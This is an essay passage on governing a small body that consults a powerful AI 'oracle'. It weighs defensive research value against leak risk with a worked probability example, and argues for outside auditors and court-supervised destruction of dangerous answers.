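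The objection is that refusing to ask can leave everyone defenceless. Defenders often need to know how to attack. Carlini and colleagues announced Mythos Preview's skill at hacking together with Project Glasswing, an effort to use the same model to secure critical software. If Anthropic had refused to look for flaws, the software's owners would have had fewer chances to fix them before somebody else found them. But Anthropic shared the model with outside organizations, so the rule would have allowed this work. It would also allow most defensive research, since somebody outside the body has to write the patch or make the vaccine.

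There are exceptions. Suppose the oracle could name the one laboratory chemical without which nobody can build a terrible new weapon. The members could have customs officers restrict it along with forty others, and never explain why. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance over fifty years of somebody else inventing and using the weapon, and that the restriction would halve it. If the answer leaked from the body, the chance of an attack would rise by 2 percentage points. Asking then reduces the danger only if

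L × 2% < 0.5%,

which means that L, the chance of a leak within fifty years, must be below 25 percent. With nine members, each would have to have less than about a 1 in 1,560 chance of leaking it per year. At 1 percent a year, a leak is almost certain and the body should refuse to ask. At Grimes's rate, the chance of a leak is about 0.2 percent and the body should ask.

Even here, the members would have trouble explaining why an auditor couldn't read the answer. If nine people can be trusted with it, adding a tenth raises the chance of a leak by at most about a ninth, and the body could avoid that increase by having one fewer member read it. The rule therefore causes little loss of defensive knowledge as long as the body accepts an outside reader, and a body that refuses one gives the public good reason to suspect the question.

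Even under the rule, a harmless question may produce an unexpectedly dangerous answer. The members shouldn't be able to withhold such an answer from the auditors by declaring it too dangerous to show them. If they no longer want anyone to read it, they can ask the court to have every copy destroyed, including their own, after one auditor has read it and confirmed the reason.
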